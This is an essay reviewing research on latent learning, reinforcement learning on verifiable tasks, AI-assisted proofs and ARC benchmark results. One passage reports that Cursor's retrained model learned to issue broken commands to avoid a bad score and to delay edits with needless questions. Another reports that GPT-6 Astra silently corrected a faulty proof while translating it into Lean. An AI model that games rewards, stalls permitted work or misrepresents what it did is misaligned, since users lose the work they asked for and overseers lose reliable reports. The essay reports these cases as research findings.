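In experiments from the 1920s onwards, rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty wandered through a maze and ignored the food and water in it. When the experimenters put them back hungry or thirsty, the rats hurried to the food or water. They had learned where both were before they needed either. Psychologists call this latent learning. Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) argue in *Latent learning* that neural networks mostly lack this ability when they have to rely on their weights.

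Lukas Berglund and colleagues described the reversal curse in language models. A model trained on "A is B" statements often cannot name A when asked about B. For instance, a model that has learned "Plato taught Aristotle" from that sentence alone can answer "Whom did Plato teach?" but not "Who taught Aristotle?" Each training step on the sentence makes "Aristotle" more probable after "Plato taught", but doesn't require the network to produce "Plato" from "Aristotle". If the sentence is in the prompt, the model answers both questions easily, because attention can start from either name.

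Lampinen and colleagues measured this with invented facts, so that the networks could not learn the answers from any other text. They trained transformers from scratch on 1,000 made-up entities and 20 kinds of relation, such as "X contains Y", each with a reverse form. The training data included 20,000 forward facts and 19,800 of their reversals, and they tested the networks on the remaining 200 reversals. About one in eight training documents gave facts in both directions, which let the networks learn how reversing works.

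The networks recalled the forward facts and could reverse a fact that was in the prompt, but they scored close to zero on the 200 missing reversals. Lampinen and colleagues then trained and tested networks with the relevant old document placed in the prompt, among several irrelevant ones. These networks answered most of the missing reversals correctly. Irrelevant documents alone hardly helped, so the extra text cannot explain the improvement. The networks also had to learn how to use such material. Without the two-directional documents in training, a network with the relevant document in its prompt answered only about 12% of the missing reversals correctly.

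The same thing happened with secret codes: networks could recite a code's full list of symbols but could not encode a message with symbols they had seen only in the list and never in a practice message. In mazes, agents had often passed certain objects without having to go to them. Retrieving records of earlier visits made the agents better at finding these objects, but still much worse than they were at finding the objects they had practised on.

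The researchers always supplied the right document, so these experiments didn't test the hard part of remembering, which is finding the relevant information. Networks without retrieval still did fairly well on reversals when other facts hinted at the answer, for instance because similar entities had similar properties.

Developers can add the reversed sentences to the training data, but they have to guess which questions will come up. *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (2026) instead trained models to reason in writing before they answer. This helped considerably with conclusions that take several steps, perhaps because the model can write down a candidate answer and check it in the direction it knows. Strict reversals remained difficult, and putting the facts in the prompt still worked best.

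People show some of the same one-sidedness. Saying the alphabet backwards is hard, for example. But Michael Kahana reported in 2002 that people who have studied a pair of words can usually recall either one about equally well when given the other. Episodic memory may be part of the reason. E.P., who had lost his, learned sentences that he could complete only in their original wording, which looks much like the networks' problem. The evidence from animals is mixed. Lampinen and colleagues cite one study in which rats with damage to the hippocampus showed no latent learning, and a later one in which such rats did.

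### Notes outside the model

Retrieval gives the model a kind of notebook, like the ones many people with amnesia rely on. When the user mentions the allergy, software saves a line about it in a file or database. In a later conversation, the software finds that line and adds it to the prompt. The weights don't change, so the model doesn't forget anything it knew before. Saving a note takes very little computation, and people can read, correct or delete it.

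The drawback is that the model can use the note only if a search finds it. If the user asks for a dessert for Friday's meeting, a search for similar text may not return a line about a colleague and walnuts. Gick and Holyoak's students had the same trouble when they remembered the fortress story but did not think to use it. Notes also leave things out. Hou and colleagues describe how software that condenses a long record can drop the reason for a decision, which leads the model to undo that decision inadvertently. Longer notes reduce that risk but take up more of the prompt.

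A model's external memory can hold skills as well as facts. Voyager, a program in which a language model plays the game *Minecraft*, writes code to carry out tasks, saves the code that works, and reuses it in later tasks. Its collection of code grows while the language model's weights stay the same.

The systems people use mostly retain new information outside the network's weights. ChatGPT has been able to save notes about its users since 2024. Programming assistants such as Cline, Aider and Cursor read instruction files that programmers revise during a project. SEAL and Hope are still research systems.

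Developers also train deployed models further, usually releasing a new version some months later. The company behind the programming assistant Cursor says it can produce one every five hours by collecting billions of tokens from users' interactions with its model, turning them into reward signals, and adjusting all the weights. According to a summary on daily.dev, a site for programmers, this training led users to keep edits by one model, Composer 1.5, 2.28% more often and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%.

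These gains are small and come from what a great many users have in common. One programmer's correction is a tiny part of billions of tokens, so the model is unlikely to retain it as a specific fact it can recall for that person. The model also picked up unwanted habits. It learned to issue broken commands, which avoided a bad score, and to delay edits by asking unnecessary questions.

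## Search, feedback and new discoveries

The reward that Cursor used was a poor guide to good programming, but some fields have a much better one. A game has a winner, a program passes or fails its tests, and a proof checker accepts or rejects each step of a formal proof. Anything that distinguishes good outputs from bad ones in this way is a verifier. A network can use a verifier to learn from attempts that no person ever made.

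### Sutton's three steps

Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on learning from reward, argued in 2026 that to make discoveries, a system has to produce different options, test them, and keep the ones that work. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science* lists these steps as variation, evaluation and selective retention. Sutton sees the same pattern in evolution, the scientific method and planning.

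In Sutton's view, a model that only imitates its training examples can produce new things but lacks the second step, telling which of them are good, so the good ones get lost with the rest. Felin and Holweg likewise argued that language models produce nothing new beyond random flukes. For Sutton, though, a fluke becomes a discovery once something recognises its value. If one plausible guess in five is true, as in the example from the theory about facts seen once, a perfect verifier would accept about one discovery from every five guesses and no false claims.

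Sutton's criticism covers only models that do not evaluate their own output while in use. He counts AlphaProof, which writes formal proofs, and the programming assistant Claude Code among the systems capable of true discovery. He also includes AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, but it fits his argument badly. AlphaFold learned mainly from shapes that laboratories had already measured, and it does not test its new predictions by experiment. Many of its predictions for unmeasured proteins still turned out to be right. Evidently, a good enough generalisation can be new and correct before anyone tests it, although a test is still needed to confirm that it is correct.

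A frozen model can carry out the first two steps during use if it has a verifier. For the third step, it depends on its prompt, notes, or developers who train it further on the results.

### Learning chess from the rules

AlphaZero, another of Sutton's examples, shows what a verifier does to training data. David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind described it in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go through self-play* (2018). It started with random weights and the rules of the game, and saw no human games. It then repeated four steps:

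1. The network looks at a position, gives each legal move a probability, and estimates who will win.
2. A search program uses these numbers to explore promising continuations, 800 for each move during training, and counts how often it tried each first move.
3. The program plays one of the moves it tried most, and goes on in this way, playing both sides, until the rules decide the result.
4. Training moves the network's probabilities towards the search counts and its estimates towards the result.

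Suppose the network gives a sacrifice a probability of 10%, but the continuations after it look so good that the search spends 500 of its 800 tries there. The new target for the sacrifice is 500/800, or 62.5%. The next search begins with better guesses and so finds better moves. Apart from a small penalty on large weights, the quantity that training reduces is

(z − v)² − Σ π log p

where z is the result (1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss), v the network's estimate of it, π a move's share of the search and p the network's probability for that move.

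In chess, AlphaZero trained on 44 million games against itself. It then played 1,000 games against Stockfish, the strongest conventional program of the time, winning 155 and losing 6.

AlphaZero had played all 44 million of those games before it faced Stockfish, so in that sense it had only past data. But it generated that data from the rules and a great deal of computing, and people supplied neither the moves nor the judgements of them. AlphaZero learned no new facts about the outside world, because the rules already determine which positions are won, so in terms of the four questions this is discovery without new information.

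### Training on checkable problems

Developers use a similar method with language models. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in January 2025 that it had trained a model, R1-Zero, on problems whose answers a program could check, without giving it worked solutions during that stage of training. Its score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

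For each problem, the model writes a group of attempts, and each attempt gets a score relative to the others:

score = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose 4 of 16 attempts are right, and a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right attempt scores (1 − 0.25)/0.43, or about 1.7, and each wrong one scores about −0.6. Training then makes the tokens in the right attempts more probable and those in the wrong attempts less probable.

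If all 16 attempts fail, every reward equals the average, so every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts will have at least one success in only 1.6% of such groups. Most of the training therefore strengthens what the model could already do occasionally.

### New ability or better odds?

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), Yang Yue and colleagues asked whether this training does anything else. They compared models before and after the training using pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts.

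A hypothetical test with two problems shows how the comparison can reverse. Before training, the model solves the easier problem in 30% of attempts and the harder one in 2%. After training, it solves the easier one in 90% of attempts and never solves the harder one.

| Attempts allowed (k) | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 45% |
| 16 | 64% | 50% |
| 256 | 99.7% | 50% |

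Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt, but the original models usually solved more when both had dozens or hundreds of attempts. The researchers concluded that the training methods of the time made models more likely to produce solutions they could already reach, but narrowed the range of problems they could solve. By contrast, training a model on the written reasoning of a stronger model widened that range.

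One objection is that the original model may have reached some correct answers by lucky guesses. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so someone who guesses at random 1,000 times has a 63% chance of hitting it at least once. Yue and colleagues read some of the answers to the hardest problems and found that most of these problems had at least one properly reasoned solution. Xumeng Wen and colleagues (2025) used another model to check the reasoning on a larger scale. When they counted an attempt only if both its reasoning and its answer were right, the trained model stayed ahead on AIME problems at every number of attempts (k) they tested. This stricter count depends on the checking model's judgement, but it removes much of the original model's apparent advantage on AIME.

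Other researchers changed the training. In *ProRL* (2025), Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a small model for far longer than usual and on a wider range of tasks. It solved some kinds of puzzle that the original model had failed on every attempt. Yiyou Sun and colleagues (2025) chose programming tasks that their starting model also failed every time, and at first gave partial credit for each test a program passed. After a long period with almost no complete successes, the model's score rose abruptly to nearly 100%. Partial credit let the model learn which failures were closer to a solution, which it could not learn from a simple right-or-wrong score.

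Two studies that controlled what the model had learned beforehand help explain the disagreement. Lifan Yuan and colleagues, in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025), taught a model invented operations on strings of letters, then rewarded it for correctly applying two in a row. The model then applied longer chains than it had practised. Rewards for single operations did not have this effect. Charlie Zhang, Graham Neubig and Xiang Yue (2025) trained models from scratch on artificial arithmetic problems. Their models gained new ability, measured with 128 attempts, when the rewarded problems were slightly too hard for them. On problems a model had already mastered, the training improved only its first attempt.

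The claim that reinforcement learning only improves reliability is therefore true of some training runs and false of others. Even where it is true, reliability matters more than "only" suggests. A model that gets each step of a 200-step proof right 90% of the time will complete the proof about once in 1.4 billion attempts. At 99% per step, it will succeed about once in seven or eight. A pass@k comparison on short problems does not capture this difference.

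### A counterexample anyone can check

In 1939, Ott-Heinrich Keller posed the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns polynomial maps. These maps turn each point into another using only addition and multiplication. A map's Jacobian determinant at a point measures how much the map stretches volume nearby. If the determinant is zero somewhere, the map flattens space there and may not be reversible. Keller conjectured that a map whose determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere must have a polynomial inverse. This is easy to see with one variable, because a polynomial with a constant nonzero slope is a straight line.

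In July 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample in three dimensions, found with Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5. (Smithsonian Magazine also credits him and an Anthropic model.) It sends the point (x, y, z) to the point (P, Q, R), where

P = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

Q = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

R = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

At (0, 0, −1/4), every term except the z in P vanishes, so the result is (−1/4, 0, 0). At (1, −3/2, 13/2), xy is −3/2, so both 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy are −1/2, and

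P = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4

Q = −12/8 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0

R = 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0

Reversing the signs of x and y leaves P unchanged and reverses the signs of Q and R, so (−1, 3/2, 13/2) also maps to (−1/4, 0, 0). Three points map to the same point, so the map has no inverse.

The determinant still has to be constant. Close to the origin, P is nearly z, Q nearly y and R nearly 2x, so the determinant there is

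| 0 0 1 |
| 0 1 0 | = −2
| 2 0 0 |

Everywhere on the plane y = 0, if s = x²z, the terms again add up to (18s − 18s²) + (−2 − 18s + 18s²) = −2. A computer algebra program can confirm that the value is also −2 at every other point.

Mathematicians had looked for a proof or a counterexample for 87 years, so the training text can't have contained a recognised counterexample, though it contained the question, the theory around it and many failed attempts. The map therefore refutes the claim that a language model can only help people find what someone has already written. Mossel's worry about hidden copies is weak here, because anyone who had written this map down and understood what it was could have checked it in minutes. But we can't tell from the formula how much of the work was Alpöge's.

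Many mathematicians see such results as the product of patient search. Timothy Gowers, quoted in Gamburd's *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026), said in August that AI's successes so far were mostly counterexamples. He attributed them to "wide knowledge" and to trying many approaches that people would judge unlikely to succeed.

Alpöge and Claude could not have found the map by searching blindly. It has degree 7, and three polynomials of that degree in three variables have 360 coefficients between them. Even if each coefficient could only be 0 or 1, there would be about 10¹⁰⁸ maps to try. The finished map has a symmetry that would reduce the problem greatly. Doubling x, halving y and dividing z by 4 doubles R, halves Q and divides P by 4. In a map with this symmetry, only 26 of the 360 coefficients can be nonzero. Whether or not Alpöge and Claude used the symmetry, they had to choose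 well where to look, as people do in their own searches.

The counterexample extends to every higher dimension, because one can add coordinates and leave them unchanged. The two-dimensional case remains open. T. T. Moh showed in 1983 that a two-dimensional counterexample would need a degree above 100.

### Ten thousand agents on one problem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million-dollar Millennium Prize for determining whether, under these equations, a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that this can happen when a smooth outside force acts on a fluid that starts at rest. The official problem allows such a force.

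OpenAI ran many agents at once on an unreleased model, with tools to run code and read a stored copy of the internet. It told some groups of agents to look for a proof that fluids stay smooth and others to look for a case where that smoothness breaks down. When a smaller group solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, OpenAI moved more agents to the Navier–Stokes problem and gave them that solution. Another program, Codex, collected the most useful ideas from each group and passed them on. A group of about 10,000 agents found a proof after 88 hours, and GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to translate it into Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check.

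This is close to Sutton's three steps, with the groups supplying the variation and the shared summaries the retention. The work on Navier–Stokes took about 130 billion tokens of output, a hundredth of the training text of a large model from early 2024. As each agent's input came to include what others had found, the training text became a smaller part of what it had to work with. (OpenAI also switched to a further-trained version of the model partway through, so the weights did not stay fixed for the whole effort.)

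### A formal proof and a different written one

OpenAI released a 166-page paper with the Lean code, which Gamburd puts at 616,000 lines. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, found that the paper and the code do not match. One lemma in the paper controls m derivatives of a function using m + 4 derivatives of the function it came from. The closest Lean theorem needs m + 5 derivatives, so it proves less. The two proofs also sum different series. In a second example, about pressure, both the bound and the method of proof differ.

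In their simplest example, they gave GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative for x ≥ −1. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, whereas the original expression equals 1. When asked to translate the proof into Lean, the model used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the result. The theorem was true and the Lean proof was valid, but the user could not learn from Lean's acceptance whether the proof they had submitted was correct.

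Bastounis and colleagues claim only that the Lean check cannot confirm that OpenAI's paper is correct, not that the paper is wrong. They also prove that removing the ambiguities of mathematical prose is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. That theorem covers all possible texts and doesn't prevent experts from comparing one paper with one program. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution to the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs.

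### Whose idea was it?

Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa spent years working with pencil and paper to construct fluid flows that break down under an outside force. Howlett, in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, credits them with the approach the AI used. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) also covered OpenAI's result.

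Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Alpöge had also been developing that approach for about a year, in their own time and with help from AI. The Tom's Hardware article *OpenAI's breakthrough solution for the elusive Navier-Stokes problem overshadowed by plagiarism controversy* dates their results on simpler fluid equations to 15 August and their Lean check to 22 August. They had not published the results when OpenAI began its effort on 1 September, after hearing a rumour that someone had solved two Millennium problems. OpenAI later realised that the rumour was about Buckmaster and Alpöge.

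They had been putting their drafts into Codex, an OpenAI product. In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, Willison (2026) quotes Buckmaster, who says he asked OpenAI whether its model had trained on those sessions and got no answer. Buckmaster says he does not accuse OpenAI of theft and does not know whether it used his data. In its announcement, OpenAI denied that its researchers or agents had seen the work, but said it could not rule out that de-identified data derived from the pair's use of its products had helped to improve its models. It later said that an internal investigation had found that Buckmaster's prompts could not have influenced the system in any way.

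Outsiders cannot check that statement because they have no access to the training data or the records of the investigation. Even access might not settle the question, since the usual tracing methods can miss the relevant documents, as Yu and colleagues found. Other sources of help are less disputed. The agents could read Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's published papers, and a rumour that a problem has been solved is useful because it suggests that working on it may pay off. Both would have helped human rivals too.

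There is some evidence on each side. OpenAI points out that the version of the simpler problem it solved had no outside force, whereas the version Buckmaster and Alpöge had solved did. But Howlett notes that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof follows a method similar to theirs, and Buckmaster says almost nobody else he knew was working that way.

### The claims since September

By late November 2026, the Navier–Stokes prize had not been awarded. Clay said on 11 September that the problem had "apparently been settled", but its rules require two years in print and general acceptance by mathematicians, according to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*. OpenAI says it does not intend to claim the prize. On 20 November, Buckmaster and Alpöge posted a 79-page paper claiming a breakdown with no outside force, a stronger result. They had not yet released a file of numerical data that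 a key step depends on, so nobody else could fully check the paper.

OpenAI announced three more results on 26 October, including a proof and a disproof. The proof is of the Kakeya conjecture in any number of dimensions, which concerns how little space a needle needs to point in every direction. The disproof is of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held assumption about how slow any program must be on certain hard problems. OpenAI released the model's output for these two results so that experts could begin to examine it.

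The third concerns Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. OpenAI said its model had proved that the theory exists mathematically, which is half of another Millennium problem. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that a committee of five physicists, convened by OpenAI, said on 10 November that it was satisfied. The committee checked that the Lean statement matched the problem, and published about a million lines of code. It has not released the 1,147-page written proof, which its members "do not claim to fully understand". The proof builds on work by Tadeusz Balaban from the 1980s. The other half of the problem, the mass gap, remains open, and the physicist Edward Witten guesses that it is far off because nobody has done similar groundwork for it.

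The largest claim came on 20 November, when Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. He had worked on it with Claude, and published it as 17 million lines of Lean. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it after four checks:

- Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics.
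- Dozens of people ran the code, and it compiled without errors.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly that statement.
- Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

The first and third checks address the main weakness of formal proofs, which is that a computer can verify a different theorem from the one people care about. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* adds that a bug in one version of the checker is unlikely to recur in another. Together, these checks make an error in the Riemann result very unlikely, although no person has read the whole proof.

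In his accompanying note, Alpöge describes the work as a shared effort. According to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can understand why*, he chose the approach and steered towards a simpler version that he understood, then Claude "far outpaced" him and supplied key steps. He admits that he is not yet an expert in those parts.

### New concepts

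One can accept all these proofs and still object that the greatest discoveries are of another kind. Tom Zahavy, in *LLMs Can't Jump* (2026), argues that language models can generalise from examples and work out consequences but cannot make the leap to a new basic idea. His main example, summarised by Balani and Panda in *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026), is Einstein's principle that a person in a falling lift cannot feel gravity. Newton's physics faced no decisive crisis when Einstein began, so Zahavy thinks the idea came from imagining the fall as a bodily experience, which a language model has never had.

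Balani and Panda respond with the example of Max Planck, who proposed in 1900 that matter exchanges energy with light only in packets of size E = hν, where ν is the light's frequency and h is a constant. He did not get this idea from bodily experience. They argue that Planck had no data to generalise from, and that he gave up the idea that energy is continuous because the old theory predicted that a hot object would give off infinite energy.

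Their argument against the need for a body holds up better than their history. Physicists had measured the radiation of hot objects in detail by then. In *Max Planck: the reluctant revolutionary* (2000), the historian Helge Kragh describes how new measurements at long wavelengths contradicted the formula Planck had been defending. In October 1900 he found another that fitted both the old data and the new, and only then looked for a theory that would lead to it. The prediction of infinite energy played little part. In modern terms, his formula for the average energy at frequency ν is

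hν / (e^(hν/kT) − 1)

where T is the temperature and k a constant. When hν is a tenth of kT, this gives 0.95 kT, close to the older theory's kT. When hν is ten times kT, it gives only 0.0005 kT, so high frequencies contribute almost nothing. To derive the formula, Planck borrowed a way of counting from Ludwig Boltzmann, who had already divided energy into packets to make his sums easier. Planck's new physics thus came from new measurements, an old technique and a refusal to let the packets shrink to nothing. None of this is obviously closed to a system that can search and receive data.

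Balani and Panda think that a frozen model cannot make such a leap because its errors have no consequences for it. They cite results in which a model's answers were about as varied on hard tasks as on easy ones, while its accuracy fell from 100% to 17%. This is good evidence that a model on its own can fail to notice when it is wrong, but it does not show that the consequences have to be physical, since a proof checker that rejects a bad argument also forces the model to change its approach. They also cite a test by Sun and Saparov in which models formed good hypotheses in simple invented worlds and did much worse in complicated ones, even after reinforcement learning.

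The direct test would be to take a model trained only on text from before 1900 and give it the measurements Planck had. Models of that kind, such as talkie, are still so weak that a failure would mean little. Researchers have instead asked modern models to find laws in simulated worlds with altered physics.

In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Lisa Schut and colleagues searched AlphaZero's internal activity for patterns that guided its play but were poorly represented in its activity on human games. They gave four top grandmasters positions that illustrated each pattern. After studying AlphaZero's moves, all four did better on new positions of the same type. The sample is tiny, and some of the improvement may have come from practice. Still, AlphaZero seems to have found ideas that strong players lacked but could learn, even without words for them.

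Mathematicians set a higher standard for a concept. Peter Sarnak, quoted by Gamburd, proposes giving a theorem prover no outside data or theory and asking it to settle a conjecture by Ramanujan whose known proof rests on decades of abstract theory. He expects it to fail. The test would show whether a machine can build such theories from nothing, but failure would not distinguish machines from people, because no mathematician has ever had to do that. Gowers asks for something more attainable, a proof whose methods are new and surprising but seem natural in hindsight. Nobody can yet say whether the Riemann proof meets his standard. Alpöge says that his code "is full of garbage" and expects most of the argument to turn out to be unnecessary.

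In *Artifictional Intelligence* (2018), the sociologist Harry Collins argues that no computer will be fluent in a human language unless it is fully embedded in human society, because a language belongs to the community that speaks it and changes as its members deal with one another. If he is right, a model trained on old text could repeat a community's language but not help make it.

Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli (2025) tested a small part of this in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*. They repeatedly paired up language-model agents and rewarded each pair for choosing the same name from a list. Each agent remembered only its own recent rounds, yet whole groups settled on a shared name. The agents therefore formed a convention that their training had not fixed. But the names came from the researchers' list and described nothing,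 whereas physicists started to speak of "quanta" because they needed a word for something they had found.

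## People and models on the same unfamiliar tasks

Around 2021, Yair Lakretz and colleagues tested whether people and language models could match verbs to subjects in sentences with one clause inside another, such as "The keys that the man near the shelves carries are rusty". On the hardest sentences, people scored above chance and the models scored below it. Andrew Lampinen pointed out in *Can language models handle recursively nested grammatical structures?* (2022) that the people got instructions and practice, while the models got only the sentences. When he put a few examples in the prompt, a large model did better than the people had.

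A fair comparison therefore gives people and models the same information about the task and the same number of attempts. It also needs human participants, which EsoLang-Bench, for example, did not have. Results also depend on what the people and models have seen before. A full record of that is seldom available, so researchers usually try to design tasks that are new to everyone, then look for signs that the tasks were not new.

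### Distorted images

Robert Geirhos and colleagues compared people and image networks in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (2018). People in a laboratory saw a photograph for a fifth of a second, followed by a pattern of noise, and chose one of 16 categories, such as bear, bicycle or clock. The short display gave them little time to inspect the picture, so their task was closer to that of a network that processes an image once. The networks received the same pictures and the same 16 choices. Both groups did well on clear photographs, but the networks' accuracy fell much faster when the researchers added noise to the photographs.

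Geirhos and colleagues then trained networks on distorted pictures. The networks beat people on the distortion they were trained on but did very badly on others. Training with salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, did not help with noise that changes every pixel by a random amount, although the two look much alike to people.

By 2021 the difference in accuracy had mostly disappeared. In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, Geirhos and colleagues compared 52 networks with 90 people on 17 sets of altered images, including sketches and silhouettes. The best networks were more accurate than people on most sets. Several of them had trained on hundreds of millions of images, compared with about a million for the standard networks.

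People and networks still made different mistakes. Suppose two observers are each right about 80% of the pictures. By chance alone, both would be right or both wrong on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of them. If they actually agree on 84%, their consistency is

(0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5

On this scale, 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means both get exactly the same pictures wrong. People were much more consistent with one another than with networks, though the gap was smaller for networks trained on more images. Mostafa Dehghani and colleagues at Google found a similar trend in 2023 with pictures that combine the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. When people name either the shape or the texture, they choose the shape 96% of the time. Most networks do so 20 to 30% of the time, but Google's network with 22 billion weights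 reached 87%.

These pictures were probably no longer out-of-distribution for the best networks, because collections of hundreds of millions of web images contain many sketches, paintings and bad photographs. When Prasanna Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained networks on only the natural photographs from such a collection, the networks did much worse on drawings and other artistic versions of objects. Children seem to need less data. Lukas Huber, Geirhos and Felix Wichmann reported in 2023 that four- to six-year-olds already coped with distortions better than networks trained on the standard million photographs, and estimated that the children had needed relatively few images to do so.

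### A scrambled alphabet

Felin and Sako's puzzle with *b* and *u* swapped comes from a dispute about analogies. In 2023 Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 did at least as well as university students on several kinds of analogy problem. One kind used letter strings: if "a b c d" turns into "a b c e", what does "i j k l" turn into?

Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell suspected that the model relied on how often the ordinary alphabet appears in its training text. In 2024 they gave people and GPT models the same puzzles with a scrambled alphabet printed above each one. For example, if the new order begins h, c, r, o, t, a, and "h c r o" changes to "h c r t", then "c r o t" should change to "c r o a". People got roughly three quarters of the puzzles right and did about as well with many letters scrambled as with few. The models did worse the more letters Lewis and Mitchell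 moved.

Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied that a scrambled alphabet adds a second task, finding and counting positions in an unfamiliar list. They said models of that time did this badly for reasons unrelated to analogy. When they let GPT-4 write and run code, it solved the puzzles about as well as people. Lewis and Mitchell had checked that the models could usually name the letter before or after a given one in the new order. But some puzzles require moving two places or handling several letters at once, and small errors in these steps add up.

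Both sides are partly right. People could look back at the printed alphabet and count along it as often as they liked, while a model that must answer at once has to do this in a single pass. Running code lets a model go back and count too, but it is also a tool that the human participants did not have. The tests show that those models had not learned a rule for "next letter" that worked equally well in any alphabet. But the tests provide little evidence about current models, which usually write out intermediate steps before answering.

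Later results on the ARC puzzles suggest that models have improved considerably. These puzzles use coloured grids and also require the solver to infer a rule from examples. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% on the original set, ARC-AGI-1, and 90.4% on the harder ARC-AGI-2.

The puzzles had become familiar by then, though. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, describes giving Gemini 3 Deep Think grids written as numbers, without naming the test or saying which colour each number stood for. The model still wrote in its reasoning that 3 was green and 6 was magenta, which is the code ARC uses. The Foundation concludes that ARC data were well represented in the model's training. It adds that developers can have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, check the solutions automatically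 and train on them, which would make even the secret test puzzles resemble the training examples.

### Games without instructions

The Foundation's next test, ARC-AGI-3, consists of 135 small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys or click on a cell. There are no instructions, so the player has to find out what the keys do and how to win by trying. Each game has at least six levels, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

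The designers avoided letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go". Players need only basic ideas about objects, shapes, simple physics and things that pursue goals. To check that two games were different enough, the designers wrote the shortest program they could to solve both, and compared its length with the combined length of two separate solutions. If the single program was less than half as long, they judged the games too similar. They also ran random players for up to a million steps to check that nobody could get past the opening level by luck.

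ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes how 458 members of the public played the games at a test centre in San Francisco. People and models received the same prompt and list of available actions, and nobody told either group that this was an ARC test. Each person had one attempt at a game and earned five dollars for completing it.

At least two participants completed each game. This was a condition for inclusion, and the Foundation revised or dropped games that proved too hard for people. Individual players often failed, however. The Foundation's figures for the 25 public games add up to 145 completions in 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten people who tried the easiest game finished it, but only 2 of 14 finished the hardest.

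The scoring makes the difference between people and models look larger still. A model's score for a level is

(human actions / model actions)²

so a model that takes 100 actions where the human baseline is 10 gets 1%, as The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains. Reasoning between moves is free. The baseline was at first the second-best of about ten players. ARC Prize later changed it to the median of those who completed the level, and raised the maximum for a level from 100% to 115% so that one weak level would count less against an otherwise good game.

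A forum critic, momom2, objected that the contrast between "100% solvable" by people and less than 1% for models came from the Foundation's choice of measures. The objection is right about the 100%, which is not an average of human scores. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the published records that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. But the gap between 48% and less than 1% was still very large, and the early models mostly failed to complete the levels at all.

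Models' scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose quickly. When the test came out in March 2026, the best score was 0.50%, by Claude Opus 4.6, according to R&D World. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 0.43%. By July, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, and then 99.9% when the ARC Prize Foundation ran it with different software around the model.

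### What the model may remember

That software, called a harness, shows the model the current state of the game, passes on the model's moves, and determines how much of the earlier play stays in the prompt. The Foundation's standard harness let a model see a record of its moves and some short notes, but deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. OpenAI found that, as a result, GPT-5.6 Sol was working out the game afresh at each move.

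OpenAI changed two settings, keeping the model's reasoning from one move to the next and summarising old material instead of deleting it. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI stood to benefit from a better score, but the Foundation later found a larger effect with Astra. The table gives results on non-public games from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. "Effort" is a setting for how much the model reasons.

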